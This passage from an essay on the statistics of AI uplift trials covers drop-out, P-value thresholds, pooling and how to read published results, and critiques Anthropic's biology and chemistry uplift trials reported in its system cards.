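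As a secondary result, researchers can estimate the effect on people who use AI because the study offered it to them, as in the company experiments with GitHub Copilot. This is better than a simple per-protocol analysis because it keeps everyone in the comparison, though it assumes that the offer affects results only through use of the AI.

Monitoring drop-out takes little effort and can save a study. Researchers who notice in the second week that the control arm is losing twice as many people as the AI arm can still phone those who left or raise everyone's pay. They should make the same changes in both arms so that their efforts to keep people don't create another difference between the arms. Another guideline is to treat unequal drop-out as a possible sign that the AI is harming people.

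The guidelines are weaker on novelty. Guideline 25 includes no practice period or minimum length of use, and the advice on sensitivity checks includes no method for handling missing outcomes, such as worst-case bounds. A study could follow both and still measure only participants' first afternoon with the AI. The guidelines' creators also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

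STREAM is a standard for what AI companies should report about chemical and biological tests of their models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' recent reports with it. STREAM's 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, so a company could meet all of them without reporting anything useful about drop-out in a human trial. An appendix gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies, which includes reporting participants' training, their experience with AI and any rule-breaking.

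Some of the benchmark criteria would suit uplift studies just as well. Companies should state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, and what result would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. They should also state whether they set that threshold before seeing the results, and how long staff had to consider the evidence before release, since two days, for example, may not be enough to find out why people left the trial.

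### Is a threshold of 0.005 too strict?

Under the strictest of the 33 guidelines, researchers should claim a new effect of AI only if the P value is below 0.005. This is meant to prevent false alarms in a young field where researchers can analyse their data in many ways. But most trials are small. The median study discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants, which leaves only 55 per arm if they are split equally between two arms.

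Suppose researchers run 100 trials of that size. AI has a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations in 30 of them and no effect in the other 70.

| Result | P below 0.05 | P below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects detected | About 17 of 30 | About 7 of 30 |
| False alarms | 3 or 4 of 70 | Fewer than 1 of 70 |
| Share of announced effects that are false | 17% | 5% |
| Smallest measured effect that would pass | 0.37 | 0.54 |

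The strict threshold makes an announced effect much more believable, but it misses about three-quarters of real effects. It also exaggerates the effects that pass, because the real effect is 0.4 and a trial can reach 0.54 only if chance inflates its result by at least a third.

Some of the best-known results would not meet the guidelines' standard P-value threshold. The P value is about 0.01 for the 26% gain in the company experiments with Copilot and about 0.03 for the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct repeats of earlier studies and for trials registered in advance with more than 1,000 people per arm, but few uplift trials are that large.

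The threshold of P < 0.005 is sensible for deciding whether one small trial justifies a confident headline, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to do. An employer can reasonably try a cheap tool on weaker evidence, and a safety evaluator who waited for results to meet the threshold would ignore most real dangers. The same guideline includes better advice for researchers, which is to treat P values as a matter of degree and report effect sizes with confidence intervals.

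Researchers can pool the results of several small trials to get a large enough sample. Three trials of 110 people each together have about 165 people in each arm, almost the 167 needed to detect an effect of 0.4 at the strict threshold. Pooling works only if the trials use similar tasks, models and measures, and if researchers publish enough detail for others to combine the results.

### How to read a published figure

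Readers of a finished study can ask six questions:

1. **Which quantity is it?** A figure may describe people's first use of AI, the steady state, or what trained people can do. It may also describe everyone offered AI or only those who used it.
2. **How long had people been using the AI?** Hours of practice are more informative than the length of the study, because someone can belong to a six-month trial and start using the tool in its last week.
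3. **Who refused?** Look for people who declined to join and tasks that participants held back.
4. **Who left each arm?** The total is not enough. Readers need the number for each arm and, if possible, the reasons and the leavers' earlier scores.
5. **How did the researchers count missing outcomes?** They may have treated them as failures, left them out or estimated them. If the outcome is yes or no, readers can work out the worst-case bounds themselves.
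6. **Which decision can the figure support?** A result may be good enough for extending a pilot but too weak for buying 10,000 licences or removing a safeguard.

### An example from Anthropic

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons. They wrote complete laboratory instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

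| Who wrote the instructions | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The study measured the quality of a written plan, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect plan would be difficult to carry out. Removing the safeguards was appropriate for estimating what a determined attacker could do, but the participants may not have been skilled users. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist directing it, although it had extra tools when working alone.

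Participants had 16 hours over three days. People in the earlier trial had 16 hours over four days, and they made fewer critical failures with Opus 4.5 than the later group made with the newer Opus 4.6. The extra day may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance. Either way, a gap of one critical failure between groups this small is weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than another.

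Anthropic's account of the trial does not cover who refused to take part, whether participants were randomly assigned to groups, whether they had training in AI or whether anyone dropped out. These omissions matter in a group as small as 12. If a thirteenth person had dropped out, including them could put the average anywhere from 4.0 to 5.4, depending on how well they would have done.

Participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better instructions than those with only the internet. With groups of 12 and six, an observed difference would be significant on an ordinary test only if it exceeded about one standard deviation. The true benefit may therefore be large, but when a trial this small finds a significant benefit, its estimate tends to be too high.

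Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. The actual average of 4.3 is well above that, which is evidence that a typical biologist with this model would not write nearly flawless instructions in 16 hours. It is much weaker evidence about the most capable people. Suppose three of the 12 had written perfect instructions and the other nine had made six critical failures each. The average would have been 4.5, still well above Anthropic's threshold, even though a quarter of the group had succeeded.

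None of the 12 participants succeeded, and the best one made two critical failures. But the true success rate among similar people could still be as high as 22%. The trial would be a poor reason to remove safeguards, and Anthropic did not use it as one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company has conservatively treated earlier models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

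Anthropic's later cards contain less evidence of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic reported "significant uplift" from a trial with seven chemists who had Mythos 5 and three who had only the internet, but gave no figures for its size. Even if all seven had outperformed all three, the probability of that by chance would be one in 120, or about 0.008, so no ranking of ten people split this way could meet the 0.005 threshold.

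In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. The human tests it described were mainly experts' ratings and a planning exercise in which every team had the model. Seven of the nine participants who rated the exercise thought they could not have completed it without AI. They may be right, but no team tried to complete it without AI, and the programmers in METR's study were also sure, wrongly, that AI had helped them.
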